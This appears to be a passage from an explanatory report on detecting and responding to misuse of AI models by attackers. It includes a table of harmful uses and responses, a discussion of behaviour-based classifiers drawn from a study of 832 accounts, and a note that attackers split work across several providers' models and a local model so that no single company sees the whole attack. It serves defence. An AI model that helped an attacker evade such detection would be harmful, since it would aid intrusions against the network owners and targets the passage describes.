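| Writing malware or helping it avoid detection | Block the request and review the account | Proof that the user does security research |
| Running commands inside someone else's network | Stop the work and warn the network's owner | The owner's permission for a test |
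| Running agents against many targets in turn | Stop the work, warn the targets and look for linked accounts | Permission from every target |
| Collecting a person's private details while threatening them | Have a trained person review it urgently | Clear evidence that it is fiction |

Each response applies equally to a spy, a thief and a bored student, so a company can act before it knows which one it faces, as Anthropic did with GTG-10007. Anthropic is also moving towards detection based on behaviour. After the study of 832 accounts, it expanded its classifiers to cover the techniques that high-scoring actors used, and it is developing ways to recognise agents that carry out a series of attack steps on their own.

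Lateral movement was the best marker of a high score, but an alarm based on it alone would have picked out only 54 of the 832 accounts, so a company has to combine several signs. It also has to revise them regularly, because behaviour that is unusual today may be ordinary in a year.

Honest security testers also do many of the things in the table, which is why permission appears so often in the last column. Sorting by behaviour therefore works best when combined with verified access. A company that knows which network a customer has permission to test can ignore a simulated attack on that network and react at once to an attack on another.

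An attacker can also split the work between several companies' models and a downloaded model, so that each company sees only part of it. Companies can partly overcome this by sharing what they find.

Waiting for a pattern is too risky for the worst harms, such as biological weapons, so a company should block help from the first request.

The type of actor matters more after the company has stopped the immediate harm. By then, investigators may have payment records, linked accounts or information from a victim, all of which are better evidence of identity than skill. The right next step depends on who the actor is, since a police visit may work for a teenager but be useless for an intelligence officer abroad. Investigators should still record how confident they are in the label, because a mistake can affect later decisions. If they dismiss a clumsy account as a teenager's, for example, they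 may never check whether it belongs to a contractor who steals data for a government.
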